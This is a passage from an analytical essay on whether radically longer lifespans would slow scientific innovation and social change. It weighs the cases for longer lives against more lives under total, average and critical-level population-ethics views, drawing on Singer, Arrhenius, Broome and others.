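Fields with more scientists who had published for 20 years or longer took up new topics more slowly. Fields usually aged before they slowed, which suggests that ageing was a cause, but Cui and colleagues say they can't establish this.

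An expanded study by the same researchers and Yiling Lin appeared in *Science* in May 2026 and covers 12.5 million scientists. Steimer reports that older scientists were more likely to combine previously unconnected ideas and less likely to write "disruptive" papers. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the older work it built on. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, the paper that a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before the scientist's own first paper. Older colleagues and reviewers also push younger scientists to cite older work.

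These findings lead to very different predictions for someone 900 years into a career. If the average age of the work they cite rises by a month each year, it will reach about 83 years, which is quite recent relative to such a long career. But if their favourite paper is still the one they admired as a student, it will be over 900 years old. Forty years of data can't show which prediction is closer to the truth.

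The timing suggests that brain decline isn't the main cause. Cui and colleagues found that scientists' references start to get older as soon as their careers begin. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) puts the start later, at 41, but finds that professors who stay active keep publishing about three papers a year from 50 until they retire. Kuruc and Manley could reply that even young adults' brains have begun to accumulate damage, but they also say that gains in knowledge and skill outweigh this damage for a while.

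### Scientists who keep changing fields

Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, asked why some scientists remain innovative for longer than others. Using 49 million publications by 3 million scientists between 1900 and 2020, they measured how fast each scientist moved into new fields. The number of fields a scientist has worked in grows roughly as a power of the number of papers they have published. For Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, the exponent was 0.72, so ten times as many papers meant about five times as many fields. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, it was 0.23, so ten times as many papers meant fewer than twice as many fields.

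Lin and colleagues then followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. All groups became less likely with age to write a paper among the most disruptive 5%, including the quarter of scientists who explored new fields fastest. But this quarter remained more likely than the specialists to write such a paper throughout their careers. Late in their careers, they were about as likely to do so as specialists were at the start of theirs.

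Changing fields is associated with a higher level of innovation, but it doesn't stop the decline, and it may not cause the higher level. The scientists who explored most were already more innovative early in their careers, which suggests that they differed from other scientists in character or training. They also published fewer papers each year, and they have become rarer in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined.

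Another 2026 study, reported by Wang (2026) in China Science Daily (*资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*), gives a more favourable picture of old scientists. It covers about 206,000 people with careers of more than 40 years. As they got older, they wrote fewer highly disruptive papers, but their chance of writing one that later work didn't displace rose from about 1% to 2.2%. Fame may explain part of this, since well-known scientists attract more citations, funding and press coverage. Young scientists with a bold idea may also invite a senior one to co-sign the paper.

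All the findings about disruption depend on a measure that some researchers reject. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) states the objection in its title, and *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) calls for re-evaluating earlier results based on the index. A paper can lead people to stop citing older work without being a great discovery, and some great discoveries don't replace the work that came before them.

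### Kuruc and Manley's reply

Kuruc and Manley think that longer lives would help innovation, contrary to the "funerals objection". They argue that a larger and richer population would have more research posts, so old scientists wouldn't need to leave before young ones could start. They also argue that scientists train for so long that they reach their peak shortly before they begin to decline. A treatment that delayed ageing by 20 years would more than double the time they spend at that peak. The mathematician John von Neumann died in his early fifties, and they regard the loss of his later work as an example of how deaths harm science.

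The argument about posts is much weaker if the population isn't growing. The long-lived population could have 74% more research posts than the short-lived one because almost all its members are of working age. But once people fill the extra posts, newcomers have to wait for vacancies again, and only 0.1% of posts open up each year.

The argument about peak years doesn't depend on population growth. If it takes ten years to train a replacement, a field with 1,000 posts and 3% annual turnover needs about 290 trainees at any time. If people held their posts for 900 years, it would need 11. Experts would also keep unwritten skills and judgement that are now lost when they die.

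Whether the long-lived population would end up with more knowledge than the short-lived one depends on how much less inventive each worker became. Jones's model gives a rough idea. The table uses the same figures as before (λ = 1 and β = 3), under which the short-lived population has 3.1 times today's knowledge after a thousand years.

| Ideas per worker in the long-lived population, relative to the short-lived one | Knowledge after 1,000 years (today = 1) |
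|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8 |
| 57% | 3.1 |
| 25% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1.8 |

The long-lived population breaks even if its workers are 43% less inventive. If they are less inventive than that, it falls behind, but not very fast, because ideas get harder to find and the faster population runs into this problem sooner. Even if workers had only a quarter as many ideas, knowledge would more than double. We can't tell from the studies above which row is right, because they measure citations and the direction of research, not the total rate of discovery.

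### What ageing scientists can't tell us

Scientists who have worked for 40 years differ from beginners in many ways. Their bodies are older and they have more work to defend. They often run a laboratory and sit on committees, which leaves less time for reading. They trained in a different period, and they will soon retire. A study that compares them with beginners measures the combined effect of these differences, but an end to ageing would remove some of them and magnify others.

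The approach of retirement may be especially important. For a scientist of 65, five years spent learning a new field could take up most of their remaining career. For a scientist of 650 who doesn't age, it would take up 0.5% of the 1,000 years they could still expect to live. Some of what looks like rigidity in older scientists today may be a sensible response to having little time left.

On the other hand, a long life gives habits more time to harden. People who work in one field for 300 years might become so skilled in its methods that in any given year they would do better by staying where they were. Nobody has had a career that long, so the data can't rule this out.

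People who start a scientific career late would make a better comparison, because they are older but still new to the field. If a beginner of 60 were as open to new ideas as a beginner of 25, openness would depend more on experience than on biological age. The comparison would still cover only a few decades.

### Changes in moral and political opinion

Moral progress might depend on new people even more than science does, because experiments can't settle most moral disputes. The best estimate so far is Vaisey's finding that most cultural change now comes from new generations.

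About 1.6% of adults are new each year in the short-lived population, compared with 0.1%, a sixteenth of that share, in the long-lived one. Suppose half of the change in some attitude comes from new adults and half from people changing their minds, and that people keep changing their minds at the same rate. Change would then slow to about 53% of its present pace, or to 25% if four fifths of it came from new adults.

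However, even rare changes of mind could add up over such long lives. In the earlier example, 30% of the founders support a reform, which takes 693 years to win a majority if nobody switches sides. If 0.5% of the remaining opponents switch permanently each year, it takes only 67 years, even without any newcomers. Over the 17 years of Vaisey's longest surveys, only about 8% of opponents would have switched, and most people's opinions would look fixed. Such surveys are therefore weak evidence that opinions would stay the same for centuries. Bad ideas could also gain a majority in this way.

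Political power is a separate problem, because a ruler can stay in office long after most people have changed their minds. Kuruc and Manley point out that when dictators die of natural causes, the regime usually survives and democracy almost never follows. This is a good reason not to rely on death for political reform. But those dictators had successors who expected their own turn to come, so we can't infer from these cases what would happen under a ruler who might last a thousand years.

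### Term limits and new careers

*The ethics case for longevity science* (Han and de Magalhães, 2026) argues that societies can renew themselves through term limits, elections and cultural mobility, without relying on death. It doesn't measure how well these substitutes work. It mentions that Germany and the Nordic countries have remained innovative with ageing populations, but people there still retire after a few decades, so these countries provide little evidence about innovation at a turnover of 0.1%.

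Since 1994, US universities have not been able to make professors retire at 70, and Steimer reports that the American scientific workforce has aged faster as a result. A retirement age would make little sense for people who don't age, but limiting how many years someone can spend in one post or field could have a similar effect.

A limit would have a price, because everyone who changed fields would have to train again. The table assumes ten years of training for each new field and a 0.1% yearly risk of death:

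| Longest time in one field | Yearly turnover | Share of working time spent in training |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 2.9% | 23% |
| 100 years | 1.1% | 10% |
| 300 years | 0.4% | 4% |
| No limit | 0.1% | 1% |

A limit of 35 years would restore today's turnover but lose most of the longer peak years that Kuruc and Manley hope for. A limit of 100 years looks like a reasonable compromise, since it would keep over a third of today's turnover while requiring less than half of the training.

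Limits on particular offices might not be enough. Hardly any of the leaders whom Azoulay and colleagues studied sat on a funding panel, so limits on those seats would barely have reduced their influence. Reducing it further would have required them to leave the field. Their collaborators might also have had to give up their panel seats, since outsiders seem to have stayed away from fields where collaborators helped decide on grants.

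Term limits also can't produce young people. With a 35-year limit, a field of 1,000 posts would have 29 vacancies a year, but only about one could go to someone starting a first career. The other 28 would go to people who had spent decades or centuries in other careers. Cui and colleagues suggest that American science can partly make up for its ageing workforce by welcoming young researchers from abroad, but that wouldn't work if people everywhere lived for 1,000 years.

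The remedy therefore depends on whether an experienced person who enters a new field can do what a young newcomer does now. The outsiders who moved in after a leader's death are encouraging evidence, as is Cui and colleagues' finding that scientists cite newer work when they change topics, move to another institution or work with younger colleagues. But these scientists chose these changes, and people forced to move by a rule might be less curious. A funder could test this today by offering senior scientists grants to change fields, choosing the recipients by lottery, and comparing them with the other applicants.

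## Comparing longer lives with more lives on the total view

Slow turnover might make each year of life worse than it could have been, but the total view also counts how many years people live. Whether longer lives add years to the total depends on what stays constant as people live longer, and people make mistakes about this more often than about any other part of the subject.

### The same births or the same population

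If life expectancy rises from 80 to 1,000 years, the equation K = Be implies that the population grows if births stay the same, and that births fall if the population stays the same.

| Case | Births a year | People alive at once | Welfare a year, at one unit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lives | 125 million | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Long lives, same births | 125 million | 125 billion | 125 billion |
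| Long lives, same population | 10 million | 10 billion | 10 billion |

If the birth rate stays the same, as many people get to live as before, and each lives 12.5 times as long. Crowding would have to reduce the value of each year of life by 92% to cancel the gain, so the total view easily favours longer lives if the world can support 125 billion people. The comparison is hard only if the population stays the same size, in which case welfare each year is unchanged but 115 million fewer people are born each year.

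It is easy to switch from one comparison to the other without noticing. In *Towards Longer Lives*, a thesis on drugs that slow ageing, Wareham (2012) argues that an older society would have no fewer young innovators. This assumes that births don't fall, and in Wareham's computer model the population grows from 10,000 to about 12,500. Wareham concedes in a footnote that some of the benefit would disappear if people had to have fewer children. But when Wareham later considers whether longer lives would lower total welfare, the population has a fixed limit, so births must fall and the society would no longer have as many young innovators.

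### Five billion people or ten billion

Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, reduces the hard comparison to what he calls the pure case. In one outcome, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion live for 100 years. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody replaces them. Every year of life is equally good for everyone.

Both outcomes contain a trillion years of life, so the total view ranks them as equal. Dividing the years differently among people doesn't change their sum. In *Longevity*, MacLean (2024) quotes the philosopher John Broome on this implication: "Several short lives are just as good as one long life."

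Arrhenius notes that many people think it better to extend happy lives than to create new ones, even if total welfare is somewhat lower. He still sees much in favour of what he calls Neutrality, the condition that two outcomes are equally good if they have the same total welfare and perfect equality within each, other things being equal. Anyone who accepts Neutrality has to choose between longer lives and more lives by estimating which would produce more welfare.

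An accomplishment or posthumous fame might make a life better without making it better at any particular time. In the pure case, Arrhenius assumes that the two outcomes are equally good in this respect. He also leaves out any value a long life might have just for being long, since that is what he wants to investigate.

Other writers break the tie by appealing to something besides welfare. Aubrey de Grey claims a fundamental right to carry on living, and the bioethicist Leon Kass says that a life without death would not be human. Arrhenius finds it unsatisfactory simply to postulate such a right, and doubts that a non-human life would have to be a worse one. (He also examines critical levels and the harm to people who could have lived longer, which later sections take up.)

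The running example has the same structure. Over 1,000 years, the short-lived population has 125 billion births and the long-lived one has 10 billion:

125 billion × 80 = 10 billion × 1,000 = 10 trillion.

The long-lived population has 115 billion fewer people over that period. This is no loss on the total view, because the people who do live have as many extra years between them as the other 115 billion would have lived.

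### If later years are worth more or less

The tie depends on each year adding one unit of welfare. If a life of T years instead has a total welfare of T^0.9, each tenfold increase in age lowers the value of a year by about a fifth, so a year at age 1,000 is worth 63% as much as a year at age 10. With T^1.1, later years are worth more than early ones.

| Lifetime welfare of a life of T years | Short-lived total over 1,000 years | Long-lived total | Difference |
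|---|---|---|---|
| T^0.9 | 6.5 trillion | 5.0 trillion | −22% |
| T | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | None |
| T^1.1 | 15.5 trillion | 20.0 trillion | +29% |

These small changes to the exponent matter so much because the lives differ so much in length.

The table treats everyone in the long-lived population as living exactly 1,000 years, but with a constant risk of death, their lifespans would vary greatly. USC Dornsife calculates that at that risk, about 16 of today's 8.2 billion people would still be alive after 20,000 years. This variation increases the 22% loss to 25% if later years are worth less, and the 29% gain to 35% if they are worth more.

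Nobody knows the right exponent. Much of the philosophical debate is in effect about whether it is above or below 1.

### Singer's life-doubling drug

In 1991 the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer gave an example in which it is below 1. Russell Blackford, a philosopher who disagrees with him, describes the example in an article for IEET (2009), an institute that studies the ethics of new technology. A drug slows ageing from middle age onwards, so people live to about 150 instead of 75. In the extra years they are about as healthy as people in their sixties or seventies today, and life may have lost some of its freshness. Those years are somewhat less happy than the first 75, but still well worth living. The planet's resources are limited, so only half as many people can be born.

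Some illustrative numbers make Singer's argument easier to follow. Suppose each of the first 75 years of a life is worth 1 and each later year is worth 0.8. Someone who takes the drug and lives for 150 years has a lifetime welfare of 135 instead of 75. Without the drug, two people could live one after the other in the same 150 years, for a total of 150. The drug therefore makes each life 80% better but lowers total welfare by 10%. Singer concluded that we should not develop it.

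Any value below 1 gives the same result. When the population can't grow, each extra year for one person replaces a year that someone new would have lived. The extra years therefore have to be as good as the average year of an ordinary life, not just worth living.

Singer later sounded more favourable to long lives. In *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?* (The Moscow Times, 2012), he called anti-ageing research a better bet than areas of medicine with much more funding. He also asked again whether fewer, longer lives are better than more, shorter ones, and offered one reason to think so: only people who are born can know what death takes from them. That reason has no weight on the total view, because it concerns whether people can know what they are missing.

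### Would the extra years be worse?

Wareham replies that Singer's drug extends only the less healthy part of life, whereas a drug that slowed ageing from early on would also extend the healthy part. His example has a constant population of one million over 400 years and counts a year of declining health as half a healthy year:

| | Ordinary ageing | Slowed ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years | 65 | 80 |
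| Years of decline | 15 | 20 |
| Value of a life, in healthy years | 72.5 | 90 |
| Generations in 400 years | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 362.5 million | 360 million |

Slowed ageing still gives a lower total than ordinary ageing, but the difference is less than 1%. Wareham says that slowed ageing would give 5.5 million more healthy years if a year of decline were worth 0.6 of a healthy year instead of 0.5. This is true only if the higher value applies to slowed ageing alone. If it applies to both, ordinary ageing still gives the higher total, 370 million healthy years compared with 368 million.

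The average year of decline may be better with slowed ageing, because people are usually sickest in the last year or so before death, which is a smaller part of 20 years than of 15, and because the drug might also treat chronic diseases. Slowed ageing would do equally well if each of its years of decline were worth just 0.53. Singer's premise therefore doesn't clearly fail for such a drug, but the gap is far too small to justify banning it.

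Total welfare in this example depends on the healthy share of a life, which is about 81% with ordinary ageing and 80% with slowed ageing. If ageing stopped, the share would be 100%. With Wareham's 15 years of decline, the average year in the short-lived population is worth 0.91, and the long-lived population's total is 10% higher. The long-lived population would still have the higher total as long as its years after 65 were worth, on average, more than 90% of a healthy year.

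Walker (2007) also disputes Singer's assumption that later years are less happy. In *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, he cites research in which people are on average happiest late in life. Blackford (2007) reports in *Double your life span* that happiness seems to follow a U-shape, with its lowest point in the late thirties or early forties.

This is some evidence against Singer, since the people in these studies were happier despite worse health. It is much weaker evidence about life at age 500. Blackford suggests that people around 40 are unhappy because of heavy responsibilities. If so, the later rise in happiness may partly come from retirement, which a long-lived population could hardly afford.

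Walker also argues that happy people are more likely to choose a long life. Suppose a year of life is worth 1.2 to half of all people born and 0.8 to the other half, and the happier half choose to live 1,000 years while the others die at 80. Happier people would then make up 93% of the population at any time, and the average year would be worth 1.17 instead of 1. But unhappy people may choose long lives too. MacLean observes that people whose lives are miserable on the whole often fight hard to stay alive. If everyone took the treatment, as in the running example, this gain would disappear.

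### Lewis's case for shorter lives

Singer's argument depends on a limit to population, and one could object that better technology will keep raising that limit. Lewis replies in *How much life does a man need?* that the universe has limited energy and will not support life forever, so there is a finite amount of life to share out, however well we use that energy.

Lewis would distribute years of life by a prioritarian rule, which gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is over their whole life. The rule adds up lives as the total view does, but first applies a function that rises more and more slowly with lifetime welfare. If every year is equally good and the function is the square root, ten lives of 70 years have a total value of about 84, while one life of 700 years has a value of about 26.

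Lewis imagines ten possible people who don't know which of them will exist. They must choose between one of them living for 700 years, which gives each a one-in-ten chance of existing, and all ten living for 70 years. He thinks they would choose the certain 70 years. Since the expected number of years is 70 either way, their choice depends entirely on their dislike of risk. The thought experiment also relies on the assumption that never existing is like losing a gamble, which many philosophers deny.

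One objection is that two lives of 40 years would then be better than one of 80, and billions of lives lasting microseconds better still. Lewis replies that childhood is partly preparation for adulthood, when people can enjoy love, art and children of their own, so cutting life short wastes that preparation. After that, he expects each extra decade to add less than the one before, because people do what matters most to them first. The best length of life is therefore long enough to benefit from this preparation but short enough to avoid most of the decline in value. This argument also works on the plain total view, since a new person starts again with the more valuable decades.

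Lewis estimates the best length of life at 50 to 60 years, which is shorter than most lives in rich countries today. He bases this on his own preferences between gambles, such as a certain 60 years over a three-quarters chance of 80, and warns that such judgements are prone to bias. He accepts that medicine should then mostly stop trying to prolong the lives of people who are no longer young. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the argument.

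He also admits that flat or rising returns to lifespan could defeat it. That is right for the plain total view, but under the square-root rule a fairly short life can be best even if every adult year is equally good. For example, if 20 years of childhood had no value in themselves, the best length would be 40 years. Anyone defending longer lives against Lewis must therefore also reject a weighting this strong.

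### Boredom, memory and long projects

The best-known reason to expect falling returns comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. He argued that some desires, such as raising children or writing a novel, give people a reason to go on living. Someone who lived long enough would satisfy them all and then either be bored or have to become a very different person. One reply, published by the World Economic Forum (2018), is that people can take on new projects without losing their identity, especially if their friends live longer too.

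In *Value in Very Long Lives*, Greene (2017) points out that experiences become boring only if we remember having had them. A restaurant can seem new to someone who has forgotten their last visit. If memories faded slowly, as ours do, people could repeat the same pleasures every few hundred years without noticing. Greene adds that medicine might treat boredom as it now treats anxiety, and that we don't think taking anxiety medication turns people into someone else.

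But forgetting also makes a long life less valuable in some ways. A scientist who has forgotten a field can enjoy learning it again but can't build on it, and a couple who have forgotten their first three centuries together have lost part of what made the marriage valuable. Fading memory would keep the value of later years from falling, but also from rising very far. A life of 1,000 years would then be rather like several shorter lives in a row with only one childhood, and its exponent would be close to 1.

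MacLean isn't worried about boredom either, but thinks extra years usually add nothing to the value of a life that is already full. He compares them to another self-portrait by Rembrandt, which wouldn't change our view of Rembrandt's greatness. He then compares two worlds with the same constant population, one where people live for 80 years and one where they live for 100. He prefers the world with shorter lives, because more people get to live and "new blood" makes a society livelier.

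MacLean doesn't think a life's value is a sum of the good things in it, so he isn't defending the total view. But if years after 80 added no value on that view, the long-lived population's total would be about 92% lower than the short-lived population's.

A conclusion this extreme depends on 80 years being enough for a full life. MacLean accepts that our idea of a full life changes with life expectancy. He also accepts that a new kind of achievement late in life, such as the flower paintings Manet made while dying, can make a life more valuable. He calls such achievements rare, but he is thinking of another ten or twenty years of life. With another 900 years, most people would have time to try something they had never attempted.

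Later years could also be worth more. A commenter in an online discussion, also called *Life Extension versus Replacement*, says that one person who lives to 24 has more happiness than two people who live for 12 years each have between them, because life gets better as we learn things and make friends. This is convincing for children, but it doesn't show that the improvement continues after the first century. Wareham (2025), in *Superlongevity and African Ethics*, notes that African ethical theories typically connect moral excellence with age, which gives people a reason to live longer and develop further. But he also thinks that much longer lives would make it harder to keep one's identity and a sense of meaning.

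Relationships could last longer too. Someone with 100 friends of all ages would lose more than one a year in the short-lived population and about one every ten years in the long-lived population, though it might be harder to lose someone after four centuries.

The long-lived population also spends only 2% of its years in childhood, instead of 25%. If a year before 20 were worth half an adult year, this would make its total 13% higher. Including Wareham's years of decline as well would raise the advantage to 27%, which would roughly cancel the loss from an exponent of 0.9. But it isn't obvious that childhood is worth less to the child, since it may contain some of the best years of a life even if raising a child demands a great deal of parents.

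In *Is living longer living better?*, Temkin (2008) nevertheless concludes that we should favour continued reproduction over immortality. On the total view, that preference is justified only if the value of later years falls more steeply or newcomers benefit everyone else.

### Which findings about innovation would matter

That benefit could be new ideas, if slow turnover means fewer of them. But the long-lived population has 74% more workers, so even a large fall in inventiveness might do little harm. In the earlier model with λ = 1 and β = 3, its income per person after a thousand years would be about the same as the short-lived population's, even if each of its workers had only a tenth as many ideas. A finding that experienced scientists were half as inventive as newcomers would therefore not be enough to favour short lives.

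Evidence that ideas don't get harder to find would matter much more. With β at zero and a quarter as many ideas per worker, the long-lived population's income would grow by 0.44% a year instead of 1%. After a thousand years, the short-lived population would be about 160 times richer, a gap of seven doublings. If every doubling of income from today's level added 0.1 to the value of a year, a year in the long-lived population would then be worth about 30% less than one in the short-lived population.

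The total view also gives special weight to discoveries that let more people live at once. If one allowed the population to grow by a tenth without making anyone worse off, total welfare would rise by a tenth. Delaying it by a century would reduce total welfare over a thousand years by about 1%. Estimates of average income don't capture this effect, so it would help to know whether slow turnover particularly delays new ways of producing food and energy.

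How much longer lives would slow political change depends largely on how often people change their minds, which is unknown. If nobody ever did, the reform in the earlier example would win a majority about 650 years later in the long-lived population than in the short-lived one. If the reform made everyone's year 5% better, that delay would reduce total welfare over a thousand years by about 3%. If 0.5% of the remaining opponents switched sides each year, opposition would fall from 70% to 50% within about 67 years even without newcomers, and the loss would be at most about 0.3%. Delays to many reforms could still add up to a large loss.

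### Blackford's objection to the total view

Blackford thinks Singer's argument fails regardless of these estimates. Even if the later years are less happy, everyone who takes the drug is better off than they would have been without it. Nobody has harmed themselves or anyone else, so there is nobody to feel sorry for. Blackford sees no reason to accept a duty to maximise total happiness when fulfilling it would mean denying everyone a better life.

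In his article for IEET, Blackford instead asks what a benevolent person would want. He argues that such a person would want whatever lives come into being to go as well as possible, but would not want to multiply lives to increase a total. He combines this with other values, such as knowledge, art and wilderness. Han and de Magalhães also consider more than consequences, and base part of their case for longevity research on respect for people's autonomy.

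Blackford's objection is strong when applied to people who are already alive and want the drug. It is less convincing for the distant future, when the two outcomes contain mostly different people. If all that matters is how well actual lives go, a world of a thousand very fortunate people is better than a world of ten billion who are almost as fortunate. Blackford could reply that so few people could hardly sustain a rich culture. But that would explain only why the rest of the ten billion are useful, and supporters of the total view think their lives are also good in themselves.

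## Applying average and critical-level views

The total view ranks the short-lived and long-lived populations as equal, but the average and critical-level views rank the long-lived one higher. The table uses a critical level of 40, the welfare of a life with 40 good years.

| Over 1,000 years | Short-lived | Long-lived |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 125 billion | 10 billion |
| Total welfare | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
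| Average lifetime welfare | 80 | 1,000 |
| Value with a critical level of 40 | 125 billion × 40 = 5 trillion | 10 billion × 960 = 9.6 trillion |

If N people share a total welfare of T, the average is T ÷ N and the critical-level value is T − Nc, where c is the critical level. For a fixed T, both fall as N rises, so both views favour putting the same welfare into as few lives as possible. Variable-value views do too, since they lie between the total and average views. Arrhenius points out that the length of the lives doesn't itself matter here. The critical-level view ranks half as many people living twice as long equally with half as many living twice as well for the usual time.

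On both views, the long-lived population can be better even if later years are much worse. With a critical level of 40, it is better as long as its average year is worth more than 0.54, and on the average view 0.08 is enough. Singer's argument against the life-doubling drug also depends on there being no critical level. With the earlier numbers, any critical level above 15 would make one extended life better than two ordinary ones.

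### Why the neutral level might be above zero

John Broome is the best-known defender of a positive critical level, which he calls the neutral level for existence. It is the level of lifetime welfare at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, Bykvist (2007) finds two arguments for it in Broome's book *Weighing Lives*.

The first argument starts from the definition of zero welfare. A year has zero welfare if living through it is exactly as good for someone as dying before it. Broome suggests that a whole life at that level might be as bad as a life spent entirely in a coma, and that it would be better if such a life never started. If so, the neutral level must be above zero.

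Bykvist replies that a life with zero welfare at every moment can't be bad for the person living it, because then its welfare would be below zero. Broome suggests elsewhere that a life in a coma is bad because it is meaningless. But a life can also have zero welfare at every moment because its good and bad cancel out, as when someone struggles for a worthwhile goal and the pain of the effort exactly offsets the pleasure. That life isn't meaningless, and a theory based only on welfare can't distinguish it from a life in a coma. This seems a fair objection to the first argument.

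The second argument is that a positive critical level c explains why long lives are valuable. Suppose there are four periods of life to give out, each worth one unit. If one person gets all four, the value is 4 − c. If two people get two each, it is 4 − 2c, which is lower whenever c is positive. Broome's example is a couple who can either extend their child's life or have another child, with the same total welfare either way. Most people think the couple should obviously extend the existing child's life.

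Bykvist and Arrhenius both doubt that a critical level explains this judgement. Parents have special duties to a child who already exists, and that child would be worse off without the extra years, whereas nobody would be worse off if the second child were never born. Neither fact matters on the critical-level view, under which fewer, longer lives would be better even if the two outcomes had no people in common.

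Arrhenius tests the critical-level view with the case of a couple who will have a second child whatever they do. They can give their existing child 80 years of life and have a second child who lives for 40, or leave the first child with 40 years and have a different second child who lives for 80. On the critical-level view, the two options are equally good, but most people would choose the first.

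The critical level would also have to be very high to give the expected answer in every version of the couple's choice. In another of Arrhenius's cases, the existing child will live for 80 good years if the couple have no more children. If they have a baby, the baby will live for 80 good years but the first child for only 41. With a critical level of 40, one child is worth 80 − 40 = 40 and two are worth (41 − 40) + (80 − 40) = 41, so the view favours having the baby. To avoid this, the critical level has to exceed the first child's welfare if the baby is born, which is 41 here. By the same reasoning, it would have to be above 80 to favour extending someone's life from 80 years to 1,000 over creating a new person who lives for 1,000.

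### Arrhenius's objections to the critical-level view

Arrhenius then objects that the view implies extremely long lives are always better than very long ones. In a constant population of 10 billion, the births over a thousand years are worth 9.2 trillion if people live for 500 years, 9.6 trillion if they live for 1,000 and 9.96 trillion if they live for 10,000. Broome wasn't sure that giving a 100-year-old another century would be better than having a new person live for a century, but his theory implies that it would be.

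This objection doesn't look very serious, because most of the possible gain comes from the first few centuries, and no lifespan can bring the value above 10 trillion. The average view has no such ceiling, so it ranks lives of 10,000 years as ten times better than lives of 1,000.

The critical-level view has a worse problem when lives are bad. Suppose every year in both populations were worth −1. The short-lived population would have a value of 125 billion × (−120) = −15 trillion, and the long-lived one 10 billion × (−1,040) = −10.4 trillion. The critical-level view therefore implies that a thousand years of suffering for each of 10 billion people is better than 80 years for each of 125 billion. This would hold even if every year in the long-lived population were 40% worse. Anyone who thinks suffering is worse when the same people bear more of it will disagree. The average view avoids this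 result because an average of −80 is better than an average of −1,000.

Arrhenius considers the last objection decisive. The critical-level view implies what he calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with terrible lives can be better than adding people with good ones:

| People added | Lifetime welfare of each | Value of each life (c = 40) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −60 | −100 | −400 |
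| 100 | 35 | −5 | −500 |

Adding the 100 people in the second row, who each have 35 good years, is worse than adding four people whose lives contain far more bad than good. Larger numbers make the conclusion more extreme. Adding a million people with a lifetime welfare of −1,000 each has a value of −1.04 billion, and adding 210 million people with 35 good years each has a slightly lower value.

Even in the long-lived population, about 4% of people die before 40, and each of these lives lowers the population's value although every year the person lived was good.

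### Replies open to a defender

A lower critical level makes the Sadistic Conclusion less troubling, but brings back what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which led many philosophers to reject the total view. The Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

With a critical level of 40, the equivalent result is fairly mild. It takes more than 9.6 trillion people with 41 good years each to outweigh 10 billion people with 1,000. With a level of 1, enough people whose whole lives contain barely more welfare than one good year could outweigh the same 10 billion. Bykvist thinks the theory can't avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion, and advises Broome to set the level at zero and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Broome distrusts our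 intuitions about that conclusion because they involve enormous numbers. That defence wouldn't help with the Sadistic Conclusion, since the example in the table above involves only 104 people.

Broome replies that the neutral level is vague. A range of levels also comes closer to the intuition, described by Broome (2005), that the welfare of an added person is in itself ethically neutral. A single critical level makes this true only of lives at exactly that level. Thornley gives the usual rule for a range in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*: one population is at least as good as another if its value is at least as great at every level in the range. If each population has the greater value at some level in the range, neither is better, and they aren't equally good.

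With a range of critical levels from 0 to 40, the long-lived population is still better than the short-lived one, because they are equally good at 0 and the long-lived population is better at every level above it. But if the long-lived population's average year were worth 0.9, the short-lived population would be better at levels below about 8.7 and worse at higher ones, so neither would be better overall. The range also softens the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding the four terrible lives is no longer better than adding the 100 good ones, but it isn't worse either, which is still hard to believe.

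Parfit suggested a different kind of imprecision, which could let a defender choose a low critical level and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. One argument for that conclusion goes through many small steps, each making lives slightly worse but adding enough people to make the outcome better. Parfit replied that each larger population is only imprecisely as good as the one before, as Einstein and Bach might be imprecisely equal as geniuses. A chain of such comparisons doesn't show that the last population is as good as the first.

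In Parfit's final version, the imprecision comes from a conflict between the quality of the best things in life and the quantity of welfare. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, doubts that this always blocks the argument. The last population might have as many of the best things as the first, and its lives might be worse only because they contain more pain. The running example has no such conflict because all years are equally good. There would be a conflict if, for example, some great achievements took three centuries but only a short-lived population could offer a childhood among many other children.

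### Counting lives or counting years

The long-lived population's advantage disappears if the critical level applies to each year instead of each life. With a critical level of 0.5 per year, each population is worth 10 trillion − 5 trillion = 5 trillion. The populations also tie on the average view if it averages over years, since the average year is worth 1 in both.

Subtracting 0.5 for each year of an 80-year life comes to 40, so the per-year rule and the fixed rule agree about a typical life today. For a life of 1,000 years, the per-year rule subtracts 500, while the fixed rule still subtracts 40.

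In *The value of living longer*, Broome argues for judging whole lives. He compares two stationary populations that, like the short-lived and long-lived ones, differ only in how the same years are divided into lives. Someone who evaluated each moment separately would find no difference between them at any time, and so would have to rank them equally. Broome thinks this is clearly wrong, because a long life is valuable and its length doesn't show up at any single moment.

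One could try to account for length of life at each moment by counting people with a higher life expectancy as healthier throughout their lives. Broome doubts that this could be justified, since longevity seems to belong to a life as a whole. But he admits that his objection to judging moment by moment rests on the intuition that longer lives are better. Supporters of the total view reject that intuition when the total number of good years stays the same, so his example is unlikely to persuade them.

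Kuruc and Manley give other reasons to judge whole lives. If we averaged wellbeing over moments, a world where people appeared fully formed and lived happily for a few hours would be as good as one where they lived at that level for a century. If we set a critical level of 0.5 per year, giving someone extra years worth 0.3 each would make the world worse, even though it would benefit them and harm nobody. Many things we value in life also don't fit into short periods.

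However, they acknowledge that judging by years has one advantage, which matters a great deal for very long lives. Someone who lived 1,000 years worth only 0.05 each would have a lifetime welfare of 50. With a critical level of 40 per life, this life counts as +10, while a life of 35 excellent years, worth 1 each, counts as −5. With a critical level of 0.5 per year, the long life counts as −450 and the short one as +17.5.

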